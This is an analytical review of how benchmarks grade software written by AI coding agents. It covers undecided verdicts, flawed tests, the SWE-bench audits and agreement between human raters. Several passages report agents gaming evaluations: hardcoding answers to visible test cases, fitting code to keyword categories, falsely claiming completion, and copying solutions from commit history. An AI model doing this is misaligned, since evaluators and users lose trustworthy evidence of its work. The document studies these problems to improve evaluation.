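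### How dropping items biases the score

Dropping undetermined items gives the right score only if the software does as well on them as on the decided ones. If *u* is the score it would get on the undetermined items if someone could check them, then:

score after dropping − true score = (1 − e) × (s − u)

Suppose a grader can check 80 of 100 items, mostly simple ones, and the software meets 64 of them. The other 20 involve outside services or many simultaneous users, which also makes them hard to build, and the software meets only 6. Its true score is 70%, but dropping the 20 undetermined items raises it to 80%. Software with one met item and 19 undetermined ones would score 100%. If the grader can establish failures more easily than successes, dropping undetermined items makes the score too low instead.

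*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a grader for agents that operate computers and phones, contains enough data to show this bias. After an agent has attempted a task, the grader inspects the device and marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. It marks a requirement as met only if it observes the result, for example in a saved file; the agent's own claim of success is not enough. It marks a requirement as unmet only if two separate checks refute it. An attempt succeeds if all its mandatory requirements are met, fails if any is unmet, and is otherwise undecided.

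The researchers ran the grader on the same attempts at Android tasks with two sets of tools. One could only inspect the screen, and the other could also read files and databases. Their published rates correspond to 74 attempts, of which 33 (44.6%) succeeded according to the benchmark's official evaluator. The success rate according to VeriCUA depends on what happens to the undecided attempts:

| | Screen only | Screen, files and databases |
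|---|---|---|
| Attempts decided | 33 of 74 | 61 of 74 |
| Undecided count as failures | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Undecided dropped | 66.7% | 52.5% |
| Undecided count as successes | 85.1% | 60.8% |

When the grader has only the screen, dropping the undecided attempts overstates the success rate by 22 points. About 16 of those points arise because undecided attempts succeeded less often (13 of 41) than decided ones (20 of 33). The rest come from the grader's mistakes on the attempts it decided. The official rate lies within the bounds for both sets of tools, and the better tools narrow the gap between the bounds from 55 points to 18.

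VeriCUA handles recordings differently because it cannot go back and inspect the device. When its detailed investigation leaves a recording undecided, it uses a quick judgement that a model made earlier. This happened for 23% of recordings from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Every recording therefore gets a verdict, but this can hide how many the investigation left undecided. In one comparison, adding structured descriptions of the web pages to the screenshots raised the share of recordings that the investigation decided from 33% to 75%, while overall accuracy stayed at 80.0%.

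### Counting undetermined items as failures

Treating missing evidence as failure keeps software from scoring higher because it is hard to check, but it also penalises software for the grader's limits. In the Android example, the measured success rate rises from 29.7% to 43.2% when the grader gets better tools, even though the agent's attempts are the same. A software benchmark with this rule would similarly favour applications that save their data where the grader expects it over equally good ones that save it elsewhere.

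*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to everyday assistant tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. If none fails but the grader finds any ambiguous, the attempt is unresolved and counts as not passing. Only 11 of 84,600 attempts ended this way, so counting them all as passes would raise the overall pass rate by about 0.01 percentage points. The number is small partly because an attempt with even one failed criterion is counted as a failure, regardless of how many others are ambiguous.

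The recorded failures may include more doubtful cases. In 940 attempts, the agent failed every criterion, which the researchers use as a rough sign that it delivered nothing. They cannot tell from their data whether the cause was the agent, the infrastructure or the harness (the program through which a model reads files and takes actions). Meta's model Muse Wonder Full failed every criterion in 18.9% of its attempts in the Claude Code harness, but in at most 0.4% in each of the other four harnesses. Its pass rate was 38.1% in Claude Code and between 44.6% and 56.0% in the others. This suggests that some of its failures came from a problem between the model and Claude Code rather than from the difficulty of the tasks.

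A strict rule is easier to defend when the verdict only sends work back for review. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a second model, the critic, examine a coding agent's work before the agent submitted it. The critic is instructed to call the work done only if a check it ran shows that the requirement is met. It must answer "not done" if the check is inconclusive, or if the requirement is ambiguous and the agent may have misread it. If a missing tool, service or credential prevents the decisive check, the critic must report the item as unverified.

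The critic sends its objections to the agent, which can revise its work before the benchmark's own tests determine the score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, four versions of this review raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and increased costs by 13% to 25%. The researchers did not compare strict and lenient treatment of inconclusive checks, so this rule may have contributed little to the gain. A mistaken "not done" usually only adds some computation here, but in a published evaluation it lowers the software's score.

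### Excluding requirements in advance

Some benchmarks try to avoid undetermined verdicts by including only what they can check. *EvoWeb* (2026) accepts requests for changes to a web application only if the application can fulfil them offline and show the results on screen. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) builds tasks from recorded AI coding sessions, and its validator returns "evidence_incomplete" when the original material needed to establish a task cannot be recovered. Xu and colleagues publish the exclusions for each application they ask agents to rebuild.

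Excluding items in advance has an advantage over letting the grader abstain, because every generator is scored on the same items. A grader that abstains may drop different items for two generators, and one can score higher because its difficult items were the ones dropped. But excluding items in advance limits the score to the part of the specification that is convenient to check. If an evaluator excludes R5 and the booking application meets R1 to R4, the application scores 100%, even though the company doesn't know whether bookings will reach anyone's calendar. Including R5 as undetermined gives bounds of 80% and 100%.

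## Evidence from running tests

Once an evaluator has settled which requirements to check, the most common way to check them is to run tests. The evaluator writes one or more tests for each requirement item, runs the software, and counts the item as met if all its tests pass. For the booking application, part of the mapping could look like this:

| Item | Test | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Book a room from 9:00 to 10:00, then from 9:30 to 10:30 | The application refuses the second booking |
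| R1 | Book a room from 9:00 to 10:00, then from 8:00 to 11:00 | The application refuses the second booking |
| R1 | Book a room from 9:00 to 10:00, then from 11:00 to 12:00 | The application accepts both bookings |
| R2, emails | Cancel a booking with two invitees | Two emails arrive in the test mailboxes |
| R2, log | Cancel a booking | The log has a new entry |

An application that allowed only one booking per room each day would pass the first two tests, so R1 also needs the third.

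A pass shows that the software produced the expected outcome for one input in one environment. To conclude that the software meets the requirement, the evaluator has to assume that it behaves the same way on untested inputs and that the expected outcome was right. A failure can also be ambiguous. Every test in the table begins by creating a booking, so a broken booking form would cause all five to fail, and the email and log features would look unmet even if they worked.

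### Tests that accept faulty code

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The prompt asks for a function that takes two positive integers, n and m, and meets three requirements: it must average all the integers from n through m, round the result and convert it to binary, and return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty program meets the first two requirements but never compares n with m.

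| n, m | Required result | Result of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 0b11 (3 in binary) | 0b11 |
| 7, 13 | 0b1010 (10 in binary) | 0b1010 |
| 7, 5 | −1 | 0b0 |

The first two tests each run every line of the program, so line coverage is 100% even though neither checks the third requirement. The third test exposes the fault but runs no additional lines, so a tester guided by line coverage would consider it redundant.

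Tambon and colleagues propose measuring coverage of the prompt instead. Their method relies on a language model's "surprise", which is higher the less probable the model finds a piece of text. A script first splits the prompt into requirements. The model then receives the prompt and one test, and the researchers measure how surprised it is by the answer that the test follows from the prompt. They repeat the measurement while artificially increasing the model's attention to a single requirement, a technique called spotlighting. The test covers that requirement if:

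surprise with the requirement spotlighted − surprise without spotlighting < τ

The extra attention should make a test more predictable to the model if the test concerns the requirement, and less predictable otherwise, because the requirement is then a distraction. The researchers tuned the threshold τ on a few examples, and it is zero or slightly negative. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. In the example, the method links the first two tests to the first two requirements and only the third test to the third requirement.

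To find out whether this helps testers, the researchers collected 156 faulty programs whose faults a random selection of existing tests had missed. They asked a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write more tests. They gave it either the faulty code with the untested lines marked or the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked.

| | Guided by code coverage | Guided by prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|
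| HumanEval: some test made the faulty and correct programs behave differently | 54 of 88 | 81 of 88 |
| HumanEval: some test failed the faulty program and passed the correct one | 16 of 88 | 43 of 88 |
| LiveCodeBench: some test made the programs behave differently | 35 of 68 | 52 of 68 |
| LiveCodeBench: some test failed the faulty program and passed the correct one | 16 of 68 | 39 of 68 |

Using prompt coverage more than doubled the number of faults detected on each benchmark. The coverage measure itself may not be the reason, because a model that writes tests from faulty code can copy the code's mistakes into the expected outcomes. Wrong expected outcomes were common in both conditions. For 38 HumanEval faults in each condition, the model wrote at least one test whose input exposed the fault, but no such test had the right expected outcome.

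A requirement can also be covered without being tested thoroughly. The method stops looking for tests of a requirement once one test covers it, so R1 could count as covered after the 9:30 test alone. The experiments used only short Python exercises, so the method may work less well on a long specification.

Even when tests are good, a grading program that misreads their results can accept faulty software. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and excluded 45 because of defects in the original grading. Two of these defects counted requirements as met when the tests had not determined whether they were. In 35 of the excluded tasks, all from Terminal-Bench, the grading program counted skipped tests as passes. In another, it recorded that a web page had passed a security check when the browser had failed to start.

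### Tests that reject valid code

A test suite has to accept every valid solution, whereas a generator needs to find only one. To measure how well language models write such tests, Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, which involve calling software tools, changing the state of a simulated environment or repairing code. Each model wrote a checker, a program that decides whether a proposed solution is valid. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 solutions that the models had not seen, of which 1,566 were valid.

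The models' checkers rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid ones.

In one case, the task was to request several analyses of two DNA sequences from a software tool. The argument for the type of mutation was optional, with a documented default of "insertion". Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a checker that treated a missing argument as empty text and compared it with "insertion", so it rejected solutions that omitted the argument. The checker passed all the model's own tests, because every valid example in them included the argument, but it rejected four of nine valid solutions. These four contained only two distinct sets of calls, so the rejections are repeated instances of one mistake. The checker also accepted a solution with an extra call that the benchmark counts as invalid.

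Another checker was for a repair to Django, a Python framework for building websites. GPT-6 Astra wrote it to reject any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task did not forbid such changes. All four valid repairs in the evaluation changed such a file, and the checker rejected them without running them. The model had tested its checker with a repair to a different file. The same model, running in another agent program, wrote a checker that protected only the test files and ran the repaired code. This second checker accepted all four valid repairs and rejected all ten invalid ones.

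In the researchers' analysis of nine models, checkers that rejected every solution to their task accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections. Such checkers also reject every invalid solution, so a low false acceptance rate alone does not show that a test suite is good. In a benchmark, these checkers would make their tasks impossible to pass.

Both kinds of error reduce the measured difference between generators. Let *p* be the share of items that the software really meets, *a* the share of met items that the tests accept, and *r* the share of unmet items that they reject. Then:

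measured score = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

If the tests accept 80% of met items (a) and reject 95% of unmet ones (r), a generator that meets 80% of the items scores 65%, and one that meets 60% scores 50%. The true difference of 20 points shrinks to 15 because the tests multiply it by a + r − 1, which is 0.75 here. Yin and colleagues rank models by a + r − 1, expressed in points. Kimi K3 has the best result on the code tasks, 76.9. The average model accepts only 40.2% of valid code changes.

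This calculation assumes that the tests make the same errors for both generators. If one generator tends to omit optional arguments and the other always includes them, the DNA checker would penalise only the first, and could rank that generator lower even if its software meets more requirements.

Yin and colleagues suggest testing a checker both with solutions that differ in ways the task permits and with solutions that break one of the task's rules. They did not measure how much this would help.

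### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Tests written by people have similar faults. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task has one set of tests that fails on the original code and should pass after a correct repair, and another that passes beforehand and should still pass. A repair succeeds only if it passes both sets, and the generator has no access to the tests.

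When OpenAI adapted SWE-bench in 2024, it found that many tests were too specific and some were unrelated to the reported problem. It had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then commonly reported their models' scores on it.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many tests reject correct repairs, and models have seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

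For the audit of the tests, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details that a correct repair does not need | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check functions missing from the description | 18.8% |
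| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In an example of narrow tests, from the Python code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developers created for their repair. The task description never mentions that name, so a working repair that uses a different one fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In an example of wide tests, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests check the fixes for three problems that the developers solved at once, but the task describes only one of them.

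The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model often failed them. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room left for real improvement. The audit was also likely to miss weak tests, because a task whose tests accept faulty repairs is likely to look solved and so be left out.

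OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for signs that they had seen the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some original repairs or task descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. Such exposure helps more when tests are narrow, because a model trained on the original repair can supply the names that the tests require.

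OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. This time OpenAI also reported tests that accept incomplete repairs. The engineers considered such tests the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

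According to the company, the problem arises because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and never intended them as a standard for every possible solution. Hiding the tests also doesn't protect a benchmark if the answer is available elsewhere. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the record of its past changes.

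### Software fitted to the visible tests

Generators can also adapt their software to tests they can see. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the ten tasks that required a new agent, the generator could try its software on two visible cases. The researchers then ran the finished software on six hidden cases, and a language model scored the software's behavior against a rubric based on the requirements.

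Eleven of the finished programs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of them had the answers to its two visible cases written into the code. The drop reflects more than such fitting, because the researchers designed the hidden cases to include requirements that the visible ones left out. A program could also do badly because its generator never tried to meet them.

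The five tasks that required improving an existing agent allow a fairer comparison, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The generators' changes raised scores by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 points on the hidden ones. Some of this difference could still be luck, since the researchers kept whichever version scored highest on the visible cases. But the code also contains direct evidence of fitting to the visible cases. On a benchmark of office tasks, for example, two generators had their agents recognise the visible categories by keyword and follow prepared instructions for each. The agents' scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by about 15 points on the hidden ones.

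Visible tests help a generator build working software, so hiding every case is not a good solution either. In a smaller experiment with three runs per condition, generators that saw no cases averaged 0 on the PDF translator and 4.2 on a program that makes editable presentations. Generators that saw two cases averaged 34.3 and 33.5. However, the software's score on visible tests is poor evidence of how many requirements it meets.

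Wang and colleagues also found code that looked complete but did not work. Of 270 hidden runs of the newly built agents, 157 failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. A language model that reviewed the source code could not predict these failures. With the weakest generator excluded, it gave an average of 44.2 points to programs that later scored zero and 45.8 to the others. Some failures were silent. One program for updating documentation passed every validity check and reported that it had finished, but left four of its five required output categories empty in every hidden case.

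When the researchers compared the generators' final reports with the records of the work, they also found false claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones. A generator's statement that all tests pass is therefore weaker evidence than the test output.

### Requiring every test to pass

Some benchmarks count a task as complete only if every test passes. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from 100 real jobs on the freelance website Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agent receives an incomplete request, questions a language model that plays the client, and then writes the software without further help. The specification has 512 requirement items in total, each with its own tests.

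GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 88.5% of the items but completing only 67% of the tasks. Each task has about five items, so it would have completed roughly 54% of the tasks if each item were met independently. Its failures therefore cluster in certain tasks, like those in the browser games of GameASG-Bench.

Li and colleagues checked whether their tests wrongly reject correct programs or wrongly accept faulty ones. For each task, they made a reference program, a second program that does the same thing in a different way, and a third that deliberately violates one requirement. Both correct programs passed every test, and the tests for the violated requirement rejected the faulty one. These checks give better protection against error than the SWE-bench tests had, but only 100 of the 512 items were checked for false acceptance. For the others, the researchers established only that the tests fail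 on the unfinished starting project.

A failed test may also reflect a requirement that the generator never learned about. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna three different amounts of information and used the same tests each time:

| Information available | Items met | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 37.5% | 6% |
| The request and the client's answers | 82.7% | 49% |
| The full requirements | 93.2% | 75% |

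Each agent answered a question about every requirement in one run and wrote the software in another. Both runs began from the same conversation with the client, but they were separate, so the answers did not influence the software. Across nine models, the code passed its tests for 86.3% to 91.3% of the requirements that the agent had answered correctly, and for 33.9% to 68.4% of those it had answered incorrectly.

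Understanding a requirement is therefore correlated with meeting it, but neither guarantees the other. In 6.1% to 7.8% of all cases, the agent's answer was correct but its code failed. In one such case, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error while a valid empty history should not. But its program converted all input into a list, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid one. When the answer was wrong but the code passed, the agent may have worked out the right behaviour while programming, or the tests may have been too weak to expose its misunderstanding.

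Individual pass rates can be misleading when some tests were already passing before the LLM started work. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReqMemBench, in which a coding agent takes over an unfinished project and carries out a client's latest request. A build check tests whether the project still builds or its files are valid, a regression check tests whether earlier requirements still hold, and a target test checks the requested change. A delivery counts as complete only if it passes all three. The researchers ran six combinations of a model and an agent program on 37 requests.

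| | Build | Regression | Target | Complete delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the project's full message history | 58.6% | 51.4% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| Agent received the correct requirements | 96.4% | 91.0% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Project returned unchanged | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers chose only requests whose starting project passed the build and regression checks and failed the target test, which explains the last row. The high rates in the second row show that the agents broke little, but not that they did what the client asked. If the three checks counted equally, these agents would score 65.5%, slightly less than the 66.7% for returning the project unchanged.

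The target rate is so low that the tests may be at fault as well as the agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents hold on to old assumptions or make only local edits. Tests that are too narrow could also lower the rate, as in the SWE-bench tasks that even strong models kept failing. Auditing the failed submissions would help distinguish these explanations.

### Requirements that tests suit poorly

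Tests work best when a requirement has one clearly right outcome and a fixed way to observe it. Many real requirements lack one or the other. ReqMemBench has 349 requests from projects involving software, documents and circuit boards, but the researchers could validate only 37 by running tests, because the others lacked a reproducible starting project or suitable tests. Li and colleagues began with 122 freelance jobs and kept 100, leaving out design-focused jobs because they are hard to evaluate objectively.

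Requirements that permit many designs are also hard to test, because a test needs a fixed way to start the software and read the result. Li and colleagues fixed these details in advance and let the agent learn them from the task materials or the client, which avoids failures like the one over `get_annotation`. But the specification then contains names and formats that a customer may not care about.

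Evaluators can test requirements that involve outside services by simulating those services. A test of R5, for example, could check that each confirmed booking appears in a simulated calendar. A pass would show only that the application works with the simulation, which may accept requests that the company's real calendar would reject.

Prohibitions are hard to test because a test suite can try only some of the combinations they forbid. R1, for example, forbids every overlapping booking, including two that people submit at the same moment. To test R4, the evaluator has to simulate 200 people using the application at once.

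A test can check ease of use, as in R3, only through a measurable substitute. It can confirm that booking a room takes no more than four clicks, but not that people find the page easy to use.

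## Evidence from human raters

Researchers usually check an automatic grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. But people don't always agree on whether software meets a requirement. Two testers might disagree about R3 because only one finds the booking page easy to use, or about R2 because only one opened the log.

### The Agent-as-a-Judge study

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, October 2024) introduced DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Newer agents have long surpassed them, so the study is now mainly of interest for what happened among the raters.

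Many DevAI requirements have prerequisites. For example, one task asks for a script that hides text in images, for 1080p images saved in a certain folder, and for images that hide the word "FUTURE". Each of these is a prerequisite for the next.

Three of the researchers served as raters. They discussed basic standards but received minimal instructions, because the study was meant to capture the bias of ordinary human evaluation. They worked separately and spent a total of 58 hours judging the requirements for all three coding agents. Any two raters disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the verdicts, depending on the pair and the agent.

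The raters disagreed partly because they defined "satisfied" differently. One accepted code only if it ran and did what the requirement specified. Another judged from the code, the output files and the log of the agent's work. The third ran nothing and followed the requirement's wording literally, but was lenient where the wording was vague. A program that looks right but crashes could therefore get two verdicts of "met" and one of "unmet".

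The raters then debated for 9.5 hours until they agreed on every verdict. Their consensus gives these results:

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, ignoring prerequisites | 22.1% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| Requirements met, if their prerequisites must also be met | 6.6% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| Tasks with every requirement met | 0 of 55 | 1 of 55 | 1 of 55 |

Zhuge and colleagues expected the consensus to be closer to the truth than any one rater's verdicts. They point out that a majority vote of the first-round verdicts, which should cancel out individual mistakes, matched the consensus better than any single rater did. But three people who debate a verdict will often settle on the view that two of them already hold, whether or not it is right. The cases where the consensus went against the majority, about 20 requirements for each coding agent, are more persuasive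 because they suggest that one rater could change the others' minds with evidence. A mistake that all three made in the first round would probably have survived, since they had no disagreement to discuss.

### Comparing a grader with the consensus

The study's agent grader maps a project's files, finds and reads the ones that a requirement refers to, and gives a verdict. One version also received the log of the coding agent's work. The researchers compared the agent grader with a language model that lacked these tools. The table gives the share of verdicts that match the consensus and includes, for comparison, a grader that always answers "unmet".

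| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unmet" | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain language model, no log | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent grader, no log | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Agent grader, with log | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average of the three raters | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Best single rater | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Majority vote of the raters | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

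The plain model appears to do fairly well on MetaGPT mainly because MetaGPT met so few requirements. On OpenHands, it is only three points better than answering "unmet" every time. The agent grader is clearly better, and when given the log, it beats the average rater on all three coding agents.

Zhuge and colleagues conclude that such a grader could be more useful than an average person working alone. However, that average includes one rater who matched the consensus on only 76% to 83% of verdicts. The researchers also chose the grader's tools after comparing several versions on DevAI, so it may do worse on new tasks. On the other hand, the raters had an advantage because they helped to write the consensus. The grader took about two hours and cost about $31, compared with 86.5 hours of human work.

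A grader's score can also be accurate when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Without the log, the agent grader found that OpenHands met 42.6% of the requirements, one requirement away from the consensus, but it disagreed with the consensus on about 35 verdicts. Its false acceptances and false rejections almost cancelled out. On GPT-Pilot they did not, and the grader reported 53.0% instead of 44.8%.

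Comparing a grader's agreement with a human consensus to individual people's agreement with each other favours the grader, because a consensus contains less random error than one person's verdict and is easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each person with the median of the remaining raters. The paper reanalyses human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (developers' descriptions of their changes). On each of the three datasets, the model judge that had done best in the original study scored below this human baseline overall.

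Some LLM judges had seemed better than human raters on the items those raters disagreed about most. He et al. put a human rater in the model's place and found the same apparent advantage on disputed code summaries. If researchers select items because a group of raters disagreed on them, anyone outside the group will tend to look good by comparison. These ratings concern quality rather than whether software meets a requirement, but selecting disputed items would make a grader of requirements look better in the same way.

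### Raw agreement and kappa

In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) compare raters in pairs instead of pooling. In their benchmark, E2EDevBench, agents build 50 Python projects from requirements documents. To check their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, they picked ten generated projects at random, with 546 requirements in total. Three graduate students and the model independently marked each requirement as implemented or not. Pairs of students agreed on 78% to 88% of the requirements, and the model agreed with individual students on 76% to 84%. On this sample, the model agreed with the students almost as often as they agreed with each other.

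*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark despite its name, has 244 requirements for 46 web applications. People used generated applications in a browser and judged whether they met each requirement. The paper reports a kappa of 0.86 between people and 0.74 between people and the benchmark's automated tests.

Kappa corrects the raters' agreement for chance, and the correction depends on how often they say "met", so a kappa of 0.86 doesn't mean 86% agreement. The table assumes that both raters say "met" equally often.

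| Share marked "met" by each rater | Chance agreement | Kappa if they agree on 88% of items | Raw agreement needed for a kappa of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.76 | 93% |
| 70% | 58% | 0.71 | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.33 | 97% |

Agreement of 88% can therefore be good or barely better than chance. Zeng and colleagues also report that the model's verdicts correlated with each student's at above 0.62. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa equals the correlation if both raters say "met" equally often and is lower otherwise, so the weakest model-student pair probably had a kappa of about 0.6. That seems lower than the 0.74 from E2EDev, but the two studies used different software, requirements and instructions, so the difference does not show which grader is better.

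Percent agreement and kappa can rank the same raters differently. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, two people judged 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.75. A single model judgment agreed with a person slightly more often, on 89.9% of criteria, but with a slightly lower kappa of 0.74. These differences are too small to matter in practice, but a researcher could make either the people or the model look better by choosing which measure to report.

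E2EDev's figures need some caution because its description of the rating is inconsistent. The paper reports a sample of 360 applications but accounts for only 300 in the work it assigns to raters. It also mentions four raters in one place and five in another. The only applications it describes as judged by several people are five calibration examples. If the kappa of 0.86 comes from those, it covers perhaps 26 requirements, based on the benchmark's average of 5.3 per application.

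When people and tests disagree, the tests may be wrong. One E2EDev requirement is that a piano on a web page plays a note when the user clicks a key. In the published test, the step named "the system must play the sound" contains no check, so a silent piano would pass it, though a person with speakers would notice the missing sound. Lower agreement with a test like this would be some evidence that the raters are accurate.

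### Judging from linked code

People can also judge poorly because of the evidence they receive. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026) set out to create a dataset of requirements paired with code from a student-built ride-hailing application and the desktop client of Mattermost, a messaging program. GPT-5.4-mini read parts of the code and wrote requirements that the code implemented. As a control, the researchers also told the model to write some requirements that the code did not implement.

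Another agent then searched the code and highlighted the lines most relevant to each requirement. PhD students with experience in requirements engineering looked at these lines and chose between "fully implemented" and "not implemented". Leaving out the requirements that the model had deliberately worded badly, the published counts and rates give these totals:

| Instruction to the model | Judged implemented | Judged not implemented | Total |
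|---|---|---|---|
| Write an implemented requirement | 107 | 7 | 114 |
| Write an unimplemented requirement | 38 | 3 | 41 |

The students judged 94% of the supposedly implemented requirements to be implemented, and 93% of the supposedly unimplemented ones. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 73.8%, but that is the share of "implemented" verdicts that were for supposedly implemented requirements, 107 of 145.) The verdicts match the instructions in 71% of cases, but kappa is only 0.02, so they carried almost no information about what the researchers had told the model to do.

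One explanation is that the highlighted code led the students to say yes. For example, a rater deciding whether the booking application emails everyone invited to a cancelled meeting could easily accept the requirement after seeing a highlighted call to a function named `notify_invitees`, even if that function is empty. The highlighting agent's job was to find code that implements the requirement, so the students mostly saw evidence in favour. They also had no way to answer that a requirement was partly met or that they couldn't tell.

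Korn and colleagues favour the other explanation, that the labels were wrong. The model was supposed to write requirements for which there was no clear evidence in the code, but it was given only excerpts. A sensible guess about a messaging program may well describe a feature that exists in another file. If so, the students were right and the model had failed to follow its instructions.

Both explanations could be partly true, and the data cannot separate them because only one student judged whether each requirement was implemented, using the linked code alone. A better test would remove a feature from a working program, so that the right verdict is certain, and then ask raters about that feature with and without highlighted code. Li and colleagues checked their automated tests in a similar way in SWE-Clar, using programs designed to violate one requirement.

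A machine's verdict can influence people more directly than highlighted code. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts graded answers to business questions with their own rubrics before they saw the model's rubric and score. Their scores were within ten percentage points of the model's in 40% of cases. After seeing the model's score, they called it acceptable or mainly acceptable in 96% of judgments. This doesn't necessarily mean they deferred to the model. Two experts' scores were within ten points of each other in only 46.7% of cases, so an expert could reasonably accept a range of scores. But the 40% is the better estimate of how often experts would give a similar score on their own, because the 96% measures how often they would accept the model's.

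### Revising the scoring guide until raters agree

When raters disagree, researchers often revise the instructions and have them rate again. Liu and colleagues did this when choosing projects for E2EDev. Five people judged whether ten candidate projects were suitable, and their agreement was 0.47 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. After they discussed their disagreements and revised the guide, kappa rose to 0.83. It was 0.79 on a later random sample, so the improvement was not limited to the projects they had discussed.

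*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to finished software. Its 129 tasks come from real sessions with coding agents. Raters score each result 0, 1 or 2 on each of 11 aspects of quality, including whether it implements the requirements and whether the code runs. Two people score each result independently and explain their scores. A third reads both explanations, examines the software and sets the reference score. The researchers revised the scoring guide until raters agreed closely, then repeatedly revised the model grader's instructions to bring its scores closer to the reference scores.

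Raters can agree more because the guide has become clearer, for example about whether back-to-back meetings overlap. They can also agree more because someone has replaced a hard question in the guide, such as whether the page is easy to use, with an easy one, such as how many clicks a booking takes.

Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the scoring process. Shi and colleagues had models revise their software using feedback based on the guide. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points across 19 combinations of a model and an agent program. Repeating the original request produced smaller gains in the combinations they compared, so the feedback itself helped.

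This is limited evidence of validity, because the same guide determined both the feedback and the new scores. Feedback from a guide that rewarded fewer clicks would also raise scores on that guide. The individual repairs are more convincing. In one task, a model had written the server side of a workflow application but left only a placeholder for its screens. After the feedback, it added pages, forms and navigation, and browser checks confirmed that they worked. Users would consider this an improvement regardless of how the guide scored it.

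The model grader agreed with the human reference on 93.0% of usability verdicts, compared with 92.9% for human raters. These verdicts only separate a score of 0 from 1 or 2, so the agreement rates do not measure whether the grader can distinguish partly met requirements from fully met ones. The third rater had seen the first two raters' scores, so the reference is not an independent opinion. PACE-Bench also relies on expert consensus.

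### How much a validation sample can show

A grader that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can probably replace one of them for similar software and the same kind of evidence, but both could still be wrong. Suppose every requirement in E2EDevBench has a correct verdict and the students made mistakes independently and equally often. Agreement of 78% to 88% would then mean that each student was wrong on about 6% to 13% of the requirements. If they all overlooked the same faults, they would agree more often, and their real error rate would be higher than this estimate.

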